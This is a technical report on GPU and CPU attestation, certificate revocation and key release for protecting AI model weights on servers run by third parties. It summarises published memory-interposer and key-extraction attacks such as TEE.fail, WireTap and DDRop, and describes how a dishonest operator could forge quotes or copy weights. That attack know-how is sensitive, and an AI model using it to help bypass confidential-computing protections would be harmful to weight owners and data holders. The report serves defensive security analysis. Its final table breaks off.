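Nvidia documents little of what happens inside the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process for the H100, a Hopper GPU, from Nvidia's patents, its open-source driver code and traffic they intercepted between the driver and the GPU.

During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. With this key, the GPU certifies the attestation key that it creates at each start from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The full chain has five certificates:

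Nvidia root → GPU model → provisioner → device identity key → attestation key

The GPU certifies its own attestation key, so operators don't have to fetch a new certificate from Nvidia after a firmware update, whereas with Intel and AMD they do. But the device identity key never changes. Much like an attacker who stole the seed of an AMD Milan chip, someone who copied this key could certify attestation keys for any firmware version, and no update would stop them.

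New firmware produces a new attestation key, so a thief who copied only the old key would not have the new one. But the old key's certificate would still be valid. That certificate contains an identifier for the firmware that produced the key, and the verifier checks that it matches the identifier in the report. This check detects a stolen key only if the verifier also rejects the identifiers of firmware that is no longer accepted.

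The check on an H100 goes as follows:

1. The verifier, which can run inside the confidential virtual machine, collects the five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
2. It checks the signatures and looks up the certificates through OCSP, a protocol for asking a certificate's issuer online whether the certificate is still good.
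3. It requests a report with a fresh nonce and checks the signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, along with the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU card.
4. It downloads the manifests for that driver version and that VBIOS version, and checks their signatures and certificates in the same way.
5. It compares the measurements with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch fails the GPU.
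6. If everything passes, the virtual machine's software can mark the GPU as ready for work.

Different parties control the driver and VBIOS versions. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the developer chooses its version when building the image. Gu and colleagues found that driver releases usually also include the firmware for the GPU's main control processor, so a developer can fix a lot by shipping a new image. The VBIOS is on the card, and the hospital has to update it.

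Blackwell GPUs produce the same kinds of evidence as Hopper GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that Blackwell encrypts the data GPUs exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between them, while an eight-GPU Hopper server leaves that data unencrypted.

### The two things Nvidia can revoke

Nvidia can revoke a GPU's device certificate, which disqualifies only that GPU, whatever firmware it runs. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and replace it, which is the only remedy if the identity key has leaked.

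Nvidia can also revoke *the certificate behind a manifest*, which disqualifies a driver or VBIOS version on every GPU that runs it. The same guide calls that version "no longer usable" and tells users to switch to one Nvidia has not revoked. The hospital keeps its GPU, and either the developer ships an image with another driver or the hospital updates the VBIOS.

According to Nvidia's *ocsp releases*, the OCSP service has covered both kinds of certificate for the H100 since July 2023. In August 2024 Nvidia added the switches that connect GPUs within a server.

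A manifest revocation takes effect as soon as verifiers receive the new status, with no equivalent of Intel's twelve-month delay. Even honest operators fail attestation if they have not updated. Nvidia therefore has a reason to wait before revoking a widely used driver, and developers cannot assume that it will revoke a flawed version on the day it discloses the flaw.

Until then, the old version passes, because the basic check confirms only that a version has a valid manifest, not that it is recent. The public manifest service keeps a separate entry for each release. According to notes on a wiki of the IETF, the standards body behind the RATS framework, the service still listed driver 535.104.05 in April 2025, although Nvidia had by then moved on to the 550 series. A listed version can have a revoked certificate, so its listing does not prove that verifiers would have accepted that driver.

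A developer who wants to require a minimum version has to add that rule, using the version strings in the verifier's output. VBIOS versions such as 96.00.9F.00.01 contain hexadecimal digits, so software that expects decimal numbers will misread them. The first part of the version also appears to depend on the GPU generation. Gu and colleagues' H100 had a VBIOS version beginning with 96, while Intel's sample output for Blackwell has one beginning with 97. If so, a minimum written for Hopper would accept every Blackwell version.

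The more manifests a certificate covers, the more firmware versions its revocation disqualifies. The IETF notes describe a single 15-year certificate for the key that signs the manifests of one Nvidia network card. Revoking it would disqualify every firmware version whose manifest that key had signed. For GPU drivers, Nvidia advises switching to an unrevoked version, which implies that it can revoke driver versions more selectively.

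Certificates can also expire. In sample output for Blackwell published by Intel (2026), the GPU's own certificates run until 31 December 9999, so they effectively never expire. The certificates for the driver and VBIOS manifests expire in late 2027. A driver therefore stops passing attestation on a known date, even if it has no known flaws. If a GPU's key leaks, Nvidia has to revoke its certificate to stop the GPU from passing.

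### What the verifier receives

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines the verifier's output. Version 3, the newest format, has the same set of certificate fields for the GPU, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest. The table lists these fields first, then the most important others. Nvidia lets the relying party decide how to act on them, so the last column gives a sensible policy for a developer protecting model weights.

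| Field | Values | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | valid, expired, invalid, revoked | Release the key only if "valid" |
| OCSP status | good, revoked, unknown | Release the key only if "good" |
| OCSP nonce matches | true, false | If false, ask again, since somebody may have replayed an old answer |
| OCSP response valid | true, false | If false, ignore the answer, even if its status is "good" |
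| Revocation reason | Text, if the certificate is revoked | Use it to decide on a repair, not to excuse the failure |
| Expiration date | Date | Plan an update before a manifest's certificate expires |
| Attestation warning | Set when the revocation reason is "CERT_HOLD" | Withhold the key and ask Nvidia about the cause |
| Firmware identifier matches | true, false | If false, withhold the key, because the certificate belongs to other firmware |
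| Measurement result | success, fail | If "fail", have the operator reset the GPU and try again |
| Debug status | enabled, disabled | Withhold the key if "enabled" |
| Overall result | true, false | Require "true", then apply any version minimums |

The overall result covers all the GPUs in a request, up to eight in Intel's service, so a single revoked certificate should stop the model from starting on an eight-GPU server.

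"CERT_HOLD" means a certificate hold, a revocation that the issuer can later withdraw. Nvidia could use one to suspend a driver while it investigates a suspected flaw. The verifier normally rejects a manifest on hold, according to a copy of Nvidia's package notes on Socket, but the relying party can set an environment variable to accept it. Nvidia's *Evidence Policy* lists a similar setting in the newer software, and another that turns off the nonce check for OCSP responses. If the verifier runs on the hospital's server, the developer should hard-code these settings in the measured image, where the hospital cannot change them unnoticed.

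Older formats contain less detail. Version 2 combines validity, expiry and revocation into one true-or-false field for each certificate chain. A developer who sees "false" knows to withhold the key but can't tell whether the GPU needs replacing.

Nvidia's hosted service can also return an error code with no fields. Code 5002 means that a certificate is revoked, 5003 that its status is unknown, and 5001 that the service could not complete the OCSP query. Only 5001 is likely to be temporary. A key service that treated all three as outages would keep retrying a revoked GPU. If it responded to errors by switching to a weaker check, it would make the revocation ineffective.

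### How long an OCSP answer stays valid

An example in Nvidia's *API Documentation* shows a "good" OCSP response produced at 05:56 on 11 September 2024 and due for replacement 24 hours later. Verifiers can store responses, but Nvidia's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps each one until the user's time limit or its replacement time, whichever comes first.

If other answers are valid for as long as the one in the example, a hospital that saved a "good" answer just before a revocation could replay it for at most one day. With the nonce check on, the hospital could not replay it at all. Intel's revocation lists and tables, by comparison, are valid for 30 days.

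All of this depends on the key that signs the answers. In Nvidia's example, the certificate for that key was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, and carried a flag that exempted it from revocation checks. The flag is common in OCSP because checking the certificate would require another answer from the same service. But anyone who stole the key could have signed false "good" answers until the certificate expired. That key covered certificates for Hopper manifests, so a thief could not have used it to vouch for a revoked GPU.

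When the verifier cannot reach Nvidia, it retries and then stops with an error, according to the general edition of Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. This is safer than continuing without a revocation list, which the AMD library makes easy. A hospital cannot hide a revocation by blocking the connection, because its model will not start, but an accidental outage also stops an honest hospital's model from starting.

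### Hosted, local and cached checks

Nvidia offers three ways to run the check, which differ in who evaluates the report and how much they depend on a connection to Nvidia.

| Option | Who compares the measurements | Where manifests and OCSP answers come from | Without a connection to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service | Nvidia | Nvidia's own services | No result |
| Local verifier | The user's own software | Nvidia's online services | Fails once any stored answers expire |
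| Trust Outpost | The organisation that runs it | A cache on the customer's premises | Can work from cached data |

The *hosted service* is the simplest option for a developer, but it leaves Nvidia to verify its own product. Intel's attestation service also uses it when a developer asks Intel to check a processor and a GPU together. Intel verifies the processor's quote and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Intel warns that it issues no result for either chip if Nvidia's service is down, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay, in which case the whole attempt has to start again.

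With the *local verifier*, the developer doesn't have to trust Nvidia's servers to compare the measurements, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the software still uses the manifest and OCSP services online. Intel can run a local verifier too, although in June 2026 it was still improving that option's error handling. A developer who relies on it should test what happens when a certificate is revoked.

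Manifests are easier to store than OCSP responses because the correct measurements for a given driver do not change. A developer can therefore keep copies of the manifests they need and go online only to check whether Nvidia has revoked their certificates.

*Trust Outpost* is for sites that cannot connect to Nvidia or are not allowed to. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as a system on the customer's premises that caches manifests and OCSP data. Organisations can get it only by agreement with Nvidia. It suits the hospital better than the developer, who has to rely on a cache that the hospital may control. The nonce check also has to be off, because a cached OCSP response cannot contain the nonce from a later request. If responses are valid for one day, somebody has to bring in new ones daily, or the verifier has to accept expired ones. Before relying on such a site, the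 developer should ask Nvidia how old a response can be and who can extend its validity.

Nvidia can also limit access to its online services. It announced that users would need an API key, a personal access code, for all three from 15 August 2025. On 5 August, it changed how client software sends the key, which made older clients incompatible. According to Intel's documentation from June 2026, however, the key is still optional for the hosted service, though requests without one may be slowed down. A company that sells a service built on Nvidia's attestation software also needs a commercial licence.

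### No known revocation for a security flaw

There seems to be no publicly known case of Nvidia revoking a GPU's certificate or a manifest because of a security flaw. This is weak evidence that the GPUs are secure, because Nvidia could revoke a certificate without announcing it, and outsiders have had limited means of finding flaws in the mostly closed firmware.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in the H100. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves much of the accompanying information readable. The host can see which commands are in progress, and could alter that information to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers also found 1,042 register locations that the host could still read after the GPU's firewall had hidden nearly all the others. Nvidia has not explained what these locations are for. The researchers reported their findings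 to Nvidia.

Nvidia could fix the flaw in the command channel with a new driver, since both ends of the channel run software that comes with the driver. It could then force everyone to update by revoking the manifests of older drivers. Once a fix is out, a developer can set its own minimum driver version without waiting for Nvidia to revoke them.

The best-documented change in which drivers pass attestation resulted from a hardware repair rather than a security flaw. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, several drivers in the 550 series do not recognise the change, so a repaired GPU fails attestation with a measurement mismatch. Driver 550.127.05 or later fixes the problem.

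In a customer's data centre, this failure would look like tampering. If the hospital reports it, the developer should not use the advisory to justify an exception, because a dishonest operator could cite the same document. The developer can instead ship an image with the newer driver. A GPU that has only been repaired should then pass, so one that still fails has some other problem.

### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

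The nonce shows that a genuine GPU signed a report recently, but not that the GPU is in the same server as the processor. Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this in *TEE.fail*. After stealing an Intel processor's signing key, they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

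Normally, the software in the confidential virtual machine links the processor's report to the GPU's. Its driver sets up encryption keys with the GPU, and the software can refuse to send the weights to a GPU that fails the check. If the operator has forged the processor's report, that software may not be running at all. A GPU report then adds little, since the operator can obtain one from any uncompromised GPU.

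Intel's combined service places the processor and GPU results in a single signed token, but this does not solve the problem because the service collects the evidence from each independently. According to its documentation, the GPU can even be in a remote server.

Revoking GPU certificates would not help, because the borrowed GPU's key is still secret, its firmware is approved, and the OCSP answer "good" is correct. Nvidia would disqualify a working GPU, whose owner may have known nothing about the fraud, and the operator could switch to another. The stolen key belongs to the processor, so Intel has to deal with it.

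The developer could record the identifiers of the hospital's GPUs and reject reports from any others. That would stop the hospital from using a rented GPU elsewhere, but the hospital could still combine a report from its own approved GPU with a forged quote.

Nvidia's documents differ on whether its design should withstand such an attack. Its threat model for customer-run deployments excludes physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list preventing data leaks through a device on the server's memory bus as one of the design's goals. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to steal the Intel key, and both Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Nvidia encrypts data leaving its GPUs but relies on the CPU vendor to protect the server's main memory. The developer should therefore not count on protection from these attacks.

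#### Whether newer links solve the problem

Blackwell GPUs support TDISP, a protocol that brings a device such as a GPU into a confidential virtual machine's protected area, and IDE, which encrypts the physical link between the GPU and the processor. Without these, the two chips exchange encrypted data through a shared area of ordinary memory, which is slower. Both chips and any switch between them have to support TDISP and IDE, and the server needs suitable firmware and drivers. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this method partly as a future option.

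If the processor has not been compromised, TDISP should give the confidential virtual machine better evidence of which GPU is attached to it. But TDISP probably would not have stopped the relay in TEE.fail, because an attacker who can sign the processor's reports can also claim a protected link that does not exist. To prevent this, the GPU's own report would have to identify the processor at the other end of the link in a way that an attacker with the processor's signing key could not forge.

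## What vendors do when a signing key is stolen

In 2020 researchers used a processor flaw to copy Intel attestation keys. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode and replaced the keys. In 2025 another group copied an attestation key by tapping a server's memory, an attack that no update could prevent. Intel then revoked the key that the researchers had been using in public.

### SGAxe and Intel's anonymous signatures

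Researchers at the University of Michigan published SGAxe in June 2020. They used a processor flaw called CacheOut to read the keys that Intel's quoting enclave used to encrypt its stored data (The Hacker News, 2020). They then decrypted that data, which contained the machine's EPID attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation server trusted it. With the stolen keys, the researchers could pass off a fake enclave as genuine, so any secret a company sent to that enclave would go to the machine's owner.

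Under EPID, the anonymous attestation system that Intel used at the time, each machine had its own private key but belonged to a group, and a verifier checked signatures with one public key for the whole group. According to Intel, a signature carried no information about which private key made it, so a verifier with a hundred valid signatures could not tell whether they came from a hundred machines or one.

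This protected users from tracking but made it hard to revoke a single machine. An ordinary revocation list identifies certificates, and an EPID machine never showed a certificate of its own. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, describe two alternatives that Intel built into the scheme. In simplified form, each signature contains two values, B and K, and the machine's private key contains a secret f:

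K = B^f

Each attestation signature includes a value B and a second value K = B^f, where f is a secret part of the machine's signing key. B normally changes with each signature, so K changes too, and outsiders cannot link the signatures. If Intel obtains a stolen key, it can publish f, and verifiers can reject any signature in which K equals B^f. If Intel has only a suspicious signature, with values B′ and K′, it can publish those values instead. Every machine must then prove, without revealing its own f, that K′ does not equal B′^f, which the machine that made the suspicious signature cannot do.

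Intel could use these methods only if it found the stolen key or knew that a particular signature was suspect, and a careful thief would reveal neither. Revoking machines one by one would also have been a poor response to SGAxe, because an attacker might have stolen the keys from any machine with the CacheOut flaw.

Intel began sending computer makers microcode against CacheOut in January 2020. After SGAxe, it announced a TCB recovery to invalidate all earlier attestation keys on the affected machines at once. Patched machines could then get new keys, and the new microcode prevented attackers from copying them in the same way.

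Such repairs can take a long time. CrossTalk, an attack that researchers at VU Amsterdam published at the same time as SGAxe, let code on one processor core extract a private signing key from an enclave on another. The researchers sent Intel a first demonstration in September 2018, and Intel released the microcode fix 21 months later.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

A later series of attacks required opening the server. Most used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the newer one.

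| Attack | Published | Equipment | What the attacker gains | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Under $10 | False reports from a genuine AMD chip | AMD added a check to its firmware |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | About $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs Intel quotes, on servers with DDR4 | Intel called it out of scope |
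| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel's PCK, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines, on servers with DDR5 | Intel and AMD called it out of scope, but Intel revoked the researchers' key |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | False reports from a genuine Intel chip, and interference with AMD virtual machines, on servers with DDR5 | Out of scope, if both vendors apply their position on TEE.fail |

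The interposer attacks exploit a compromise in how these processors encrypt memory:

ciphertext = encrypt( key, memory address, data )

As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. The processor also has no way to check whether a ciphertext is the latest one written to that address, so old data still decrypts normally. Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs did not have these weaknesses, according to *Poster*, a short account of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. Intel gave up the stronger protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

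#### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

AMD fixed the BadRAM vulnerability with firmware. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes how the researchers altered a small chip that tells the processor about the memory module, which let them access encrypted memory, fake attestation reports and put backdoors into virtual machines. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's firmware now checks at startup whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and the attestation report shows that the chip has completed the check. A developer can refuse servers whose reports don't show this. AMD had no key to revoke, because the genuine chip had signed the false reports.

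Battering RAM gets around this check. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then later redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, according to its designers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attestation report can therefore show a completed check on a server whose memory is no longer safe. In the bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the same researchers, AMD rules out any mitigation because the attack is outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

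Researchers used the WireTap attack to steal an Intel quoting enclave's private signing key and forge quotes that looked genuine, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. Intel's revocation list covers PCK certificates but not the quoting enclave's keys, so to disqualify the stolen key, Intel would have to revoke the certificate of the PCK used to certify it.

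#### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on third-generation Xeons, which use DDR4. TEE.fail extended the threat to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, according to Intel's announcement of 28 October 2025. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for tapping server memory at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering irons. A description quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system, and an operator already has that control.

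The researchers attacked Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, which derives the PCK and underpins both SGX and TDX attestation. They recovered a server's PCK by observing its memory during a single signing operation. The server was fully patched, and Intel's tables listed it as UpToDate.

With the PCK, the researchers could certify signing keys they had generated outside any Intel quoting enclave. A verifier rates the resulting forged quotes UpToDate because the PCK certificate is genuine and lists current microcode, and the forger fills in the TDX module version.

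The researchers tested this on real systems. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, uses TDX to process millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have extracted its configuration secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. The researchers also defeated TDX's protection for applications built with dstack, a software kit from Phala Network, including two that passed Nvidia's attestation with a GPU report relayed from another computer.

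Protecting Intel's own signing enclaves would not be enough to stop the attack. In another test, on Secret Network, the researchers did not target the PCK. They extracted a private key from the enclave that ran the network's software and used it to obtain the network's master key. A confidential virtual machine uses a similar private key to unwrap the key for a model's weights, so a hospital might be able to copy the weights key without forging anything.

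An attack on an AMD server extracted a signing key from encryption software running in a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest chips hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but a device attached to the memory can still read it. The key belonged to the virtual machine's owner and was not a VCEK, so AMD had no certificate to revoke.

Intel's announcement left its "out of scope" position unchanged, so Intel has no fix to enforce for TEE.fail, and a vulnerable server keeps its UpToDate status. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, also rules out mitigations.

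#### DDRop

The TEE.fail equipment could only read memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device that runs at full speed and drops selected writes, so that the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The researchers say theirs is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

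The researchers used DDRop against TDX to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original setting, so its attestation status did not change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. In a second attack, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then issued a valid report with the false measurement.

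TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity protection, which prevents the first attack but not the second. A developer who required this mode could therefore still release the weights' key to a virtual machine that the hospital had written.

DDRop does not expose a signing key. Revoking the server's certificate would stop that server from passing attestation again, but someone would first have to discover the interposer. The attacker also needs the altered server to produce each report, whereas someone with a stolen PCK can produce reports without the original server.

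### The revocation of November 2025

The TEE.fail researchers ran a public bot that signed forged quotes with a genuine Intel key. They also supplied a sample verification tool so that people could see the quotes pass.

Intel said in a notice on its customer forum that it had updated its revocation lists to limit the effect of the bot's quotes. It asked everyone running an SGX or TDX verifier to make sure their list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, twelve days after TEE.fail became public. Intel supplied the new list through versions 2, 3 and 4 of its certificate service, so companies with older verifiers could get it without changing their software. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's quotes.

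The sample tool kept accepting them because it came with a stored copy of the old list. Intel warned about this in its notice, presumably so that nobody would conclude from the tool's result that the revocation had failed. A company whose own verifier used an old cached list would have had the same problem, but with no warning on the screen. Intel's lists are valid for 30 days, so a copy fetched just before the update could have stayed in use until about 9 December, or longer if the verifier ignored the expiry date.

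Revocation was easier here than it would have been with EPID because a modern Intel quote can be traced to a particular PCK certificate. Intel could identify the certificate to revoke using a single quote from the bot. Other customers only had to fetch the revocation list.

Intel did not say whether it had revoked only the certificate in use or every certificate it had issued for that server. A server has a different PCK for each combination of firmware versions. If Intel revoked only one certificate, the researchers could have installed a different combination, extracted the new PCK and restarted the bot.

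### A thief who stays quiet

Intel learned about this key because the researchers wanted people to see what they had done. Someone stealing a model's weights would need to forge only one quote and would send it only to the developer's key service. Intel would never see that quote if the developer ran its own verifier, and even if Intel ran the verifier, the quote would pass every check.

In other settings, a verifier might notice reports signed with the same key coming from two distant places. That check would not catch the hospital, which can send the forged quote over its own network with the PCK certificate the developer expects. An inspector might find an interposer during the theft, but the thief can remove it after copying the key, and the key will still work.

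Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to contact its product security team. The developer would first need a reason to suspect this, such as finding its model on sale elsewhere. Revoking the key then could prevent the thief from obtaining the next model, but the thief would already have the first one.

Somebody could also extract a PCK from a second-hand processor months or years before a customer installs it, and use the key later, as Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum. The fact that a certificate is not on Intel's revocation list is therefore weak evidence that its key is still secret.

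### Whether a TCB recovery would help

A TCB recovery that raises a microcode SVN gives the server a new PCK, which a thief cannot calculate from the old one. Intel recovered from SGAxe this way. Against TEE.fail, the result depends on what the recovery changes, when verifiers enforce it and who has the server.

| Situation | Does the recovery stop the thief? |
|---|---|
| The recovery changes only the TDX module | No, because the PCK stays the same |
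| It changes the PCK, and the verifier uses Intel's standard tables | Not for the first twelve months |
| It changes the PCK, the verifier enforces it at once, and the thief still has the server | Only until the thief extracts the new PCK |
| It changes the PCK, the verifier enforces it at once, and the thief no longer has access | Yes |

TCB-R 21, the February 2026 recovery, is an example of the first row. A verifier reads the module's version from the report, so a thief with a PCK that met the previous requirements can write the newer version into a forged report. The forgery passes even if the developer uses the early edition of Intel's tables.

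In the second row, the old PCK's certificate still shows the old microcode version, and the thief cannot change that. But Intel's standard tables continue to list that version as UpToDate for a year, so the thief can use the stolen key until then. The early edition removes this delay.

The third row applies to the hospital. After SGAxe, new microcode closed the leak before machines received their new keys. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated microcode cannot change the memory encryption in current processors, so an owner who extracted one PCK can extract the next with the same equipment. Intel aims for only two recoveries a year, so the owner would have to repeat the extraction at most twice a year.

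An honest owner is better off if the key was stolen before the server arrived. The previous owner has the old PCK but cannot derive the new one, and verifiers can refuse the old version. Elod asked Intel whether a company could rely on such a procedure if it also inspected the server and locked it up. Elod also asked which recovery methods Intel supports after a PCK theft, how long they take and whether they require a full TCB recovery. By 29 November 2025 nobody had replied. Without an official procedure, an owner may have to wait for a recovery that happens to change the PCK, or ask Intel to revoke the old certificate on suspicion alone.

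### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD exclude these attacks because they designed server TEEs for data centres, where somebody trustworthy controls access to the machines. Asad and colleagues defend AMD's version of this argument. A cloud company usually both houses the server and runs the hypervisor. AMD assumes that the company will not tamper with the hardware, but treats its hypervisor as untrusted. Asad and colleagues argue that TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave out physical attacks, because all three show that such attacks can break the protection.

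The distinction makes sense for a large cloud company. An attacker who takes over its hypervisor from another country cannot install an interposer. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against physical attacks, makes the same point about guarded data centres. Intel's move from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte suggests that stronger encryption would also limit how much memory can be protected. A model that needs hundreds of gigabytes of protected memory could not have run on the older design.

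The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing for protection from the cloud provider itself. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM team work, says this protection is incomplete if an attacker has even limited access to a server's motherboard. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that DDRop requires only one short visit, after which the attacker can do the rest in software. They say rogue technicians, tampering during delivery or government orders could provide that access.

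The low cost of equipment has also weakened the vendors' case. Asad and colleagues still describe these attacks as requiring specialised equipment, but the parts for DDRop cost $159 and its designers have published the plans. The main obstacle is now physical access to the server, and even that is not always necessary, since Shen and Qin extracted the root seed of AMD's Milan chips with software alone.

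The vendors' argument does little to reassure a developer whose model weights are on the hospital's server, because the hospital can open the server whenever it likes. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks, where anyone with a passing attestation report could join from any location.

After TEE.fail, some of these networks began checking that a machine was in a secure cloud facility or accepting only particular processors in known locations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related system in which organisations vouch for machines. These measures can keep out a forger whose processor is not on the list, but they don't help when the suspected thief is the hospital that houses the approved processor. The underlying weakness is in the memory encryption hardware, so the hospital would need a server with a redesigned processor.

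## How a vendor's revocation reaches a deployed model

Suppose Intel revokes the PCK certificate of the hospital's server while the developer's model is running on it. Intel publishes a new revocation list but does not notify the server, and the model keeps answering the hospital's questions. The revocation takes effect only when the server next needs a key and a verifier with the new list checks the server's attestation report.

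### The path from the list to the key

A hospital that has a model's encrypted weights still needs the key to decrypt them. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the company's own system, in which the model provider sets the policy for releasing that key. A vendor's revocation therefore matters only if it affects whether the key service releases the key.

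| Step | Who controls it | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vendor publishes a revocation or a new version table | Chip vendor | Nobody has noticed the theft, or the vendor delays enforcement |
| 2. A cache downloads the new file | Whoever runs the cache | The old file has not expired, or the site is offline |
| 3. The verifier loads the file | Whoever runs the verifier | It uses its own stored copy, or accepts expired files |
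| 4. The virtual machine attests again | The developer's software sets the schedule, and the operator controls power and network | The software never has to ask again |
| 5. The verifier applies the policy | Developer, if it runs or configures the verifier | The policy accepts outdated machines |
| 6. The key service refuses the next key | Developer | The machine already has every key it needs |
| 7. The software deletes the weights from memory | The developer's software, as long as the TEE holds | The developer never built this step, or the operator has already copied the weights |

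How long the second step takes depends on the caching software. The cache that Intel supplies downloads new lists and tables at 1 a.m. every day by default. Intel's *Cache Fill Modes* explains that in one mode the cache answers requests from storage, without contacting Intel, as long as the stored file is still valid. At a site with no internet connection, an administrator has to bring the files in by hand.

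Other software waits much longer. *attest-pccs*, an open-source cache, replaces a file only 300 seconds before it expires. Intel's files are valid for 30 days, so this cache could miss a revocation for almost all of that time even when working as designed. The verifier may also store files. The sample settings in Microsoft's *Trusted Hardware Identity Management* keep machine certificates and collateral for 24 hours. The delays from these caches can add up, but a verifier that checks expiry dates limits the total to the file's validity period. Intel's 2023 guidance allows for a later expiry date if platform owners need more time to install updates.

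A TCB recovery requires more work from the cache's administrator than a revocation does. According to Intel's *Cache Management Flows*, the administrator has to refresh the certificates of individual machines and the shared tables in separate requests. If the hospital has not yet installed the new microcode when Intel announces the recovery, Intel's service may return "Not available" instead of the new certificate. The cache then serves the best older certificate it has.

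In one mode, the cache keeps requesting the missing certificate until it receives it. In the other two, the administrator has to repeat the request after the hospital installs the update. Otherwise, the repaired server still looks outdated, which locks out an honest hospital. An old revocation list causes the opposite problem by letting in a dishonest hospital.

### Why a running model keeps running

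Mihalcea (2026) warns in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for the IETF, that evidence from the start of a network connection cannot guarantee that the machine will stay trustworthy until the connection ends.

The RATS framework, IETF's *RFC 9334*, gives a simple test for how long a relying party may act on a verifier's result:

time of use − time of the verifier's result < limit

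Suppose the limit is 24 hours and the verifier approves the hospital's server at 9 a.m. If Intel revokes the certificate at noon, the approval remains usable until 9 a.m. the next day. The developer has to choose the limit and decide what happens to the model when an approval expires.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system that repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. A node that fails goes offline immediately, and the scheduler moves its jobs to other nodes. Taking the node off the schedule protects jobs that would otherwise have gone to it, but does not erase the disk key that the key service released to it at startup or anything already in its memory.

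A developer can also write software that needs regular permission from the key service to keep running. If the key service refuses, or no answer arrives in time, the software deletes its keys, clears the weights from the processor and the GPU, and stops. The hospital cannot remove this rule without changing the software's measurement. The hospital could pause the virtual machine before the deadline, so the software should also get a new answer from the key service whenever the virtual machine resumes.

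This works only while the TEE protects the software. A hospital that has already copied the weights can let the software shut down on schedule and run its copy on an ordinary server.

The time between checks also affects reliability, because each check needs a working network, verifier and key service. An interval of 72 minutes means 20 checks a day. Mihalcea suggests that a relying party should also be able to request new evidence on demand. A developer could then normally check once a day and order an extra check as soon as Intel announces a revocation. If the hospital blocked the extra check, the daily deadline would still apply.

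### Adding up the delay

The longest time for which an untrustworthy machine can keep getting keys is roughly a sum of four parts:

delay = time to detect + time for the vendor to publish + cache lifetime + time until the next required key release

The last two parts are upper limits. The cache may have downloaded its file just before the vendor published a new one, and the server may have passed a check just before the new file reached the verifier. On average, each wait would be about half as long. If the software never needs another key, the last part has no limit and the revocation does not affect the running model.

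#### A firmware flaw and Intel's standard tables

Suppose the hospital does not install the TDX module update that Intel required in TCB-R 21, the recovery of 10 February 2026. The developer's policy does not allow any server marked OutOfDate, and the software needs permission from the key service once a day. The count starts on the day of disclosure, so detection adds zero days. All figures are in days.

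| Arrangement | Detect | Publish | Cache | Next key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
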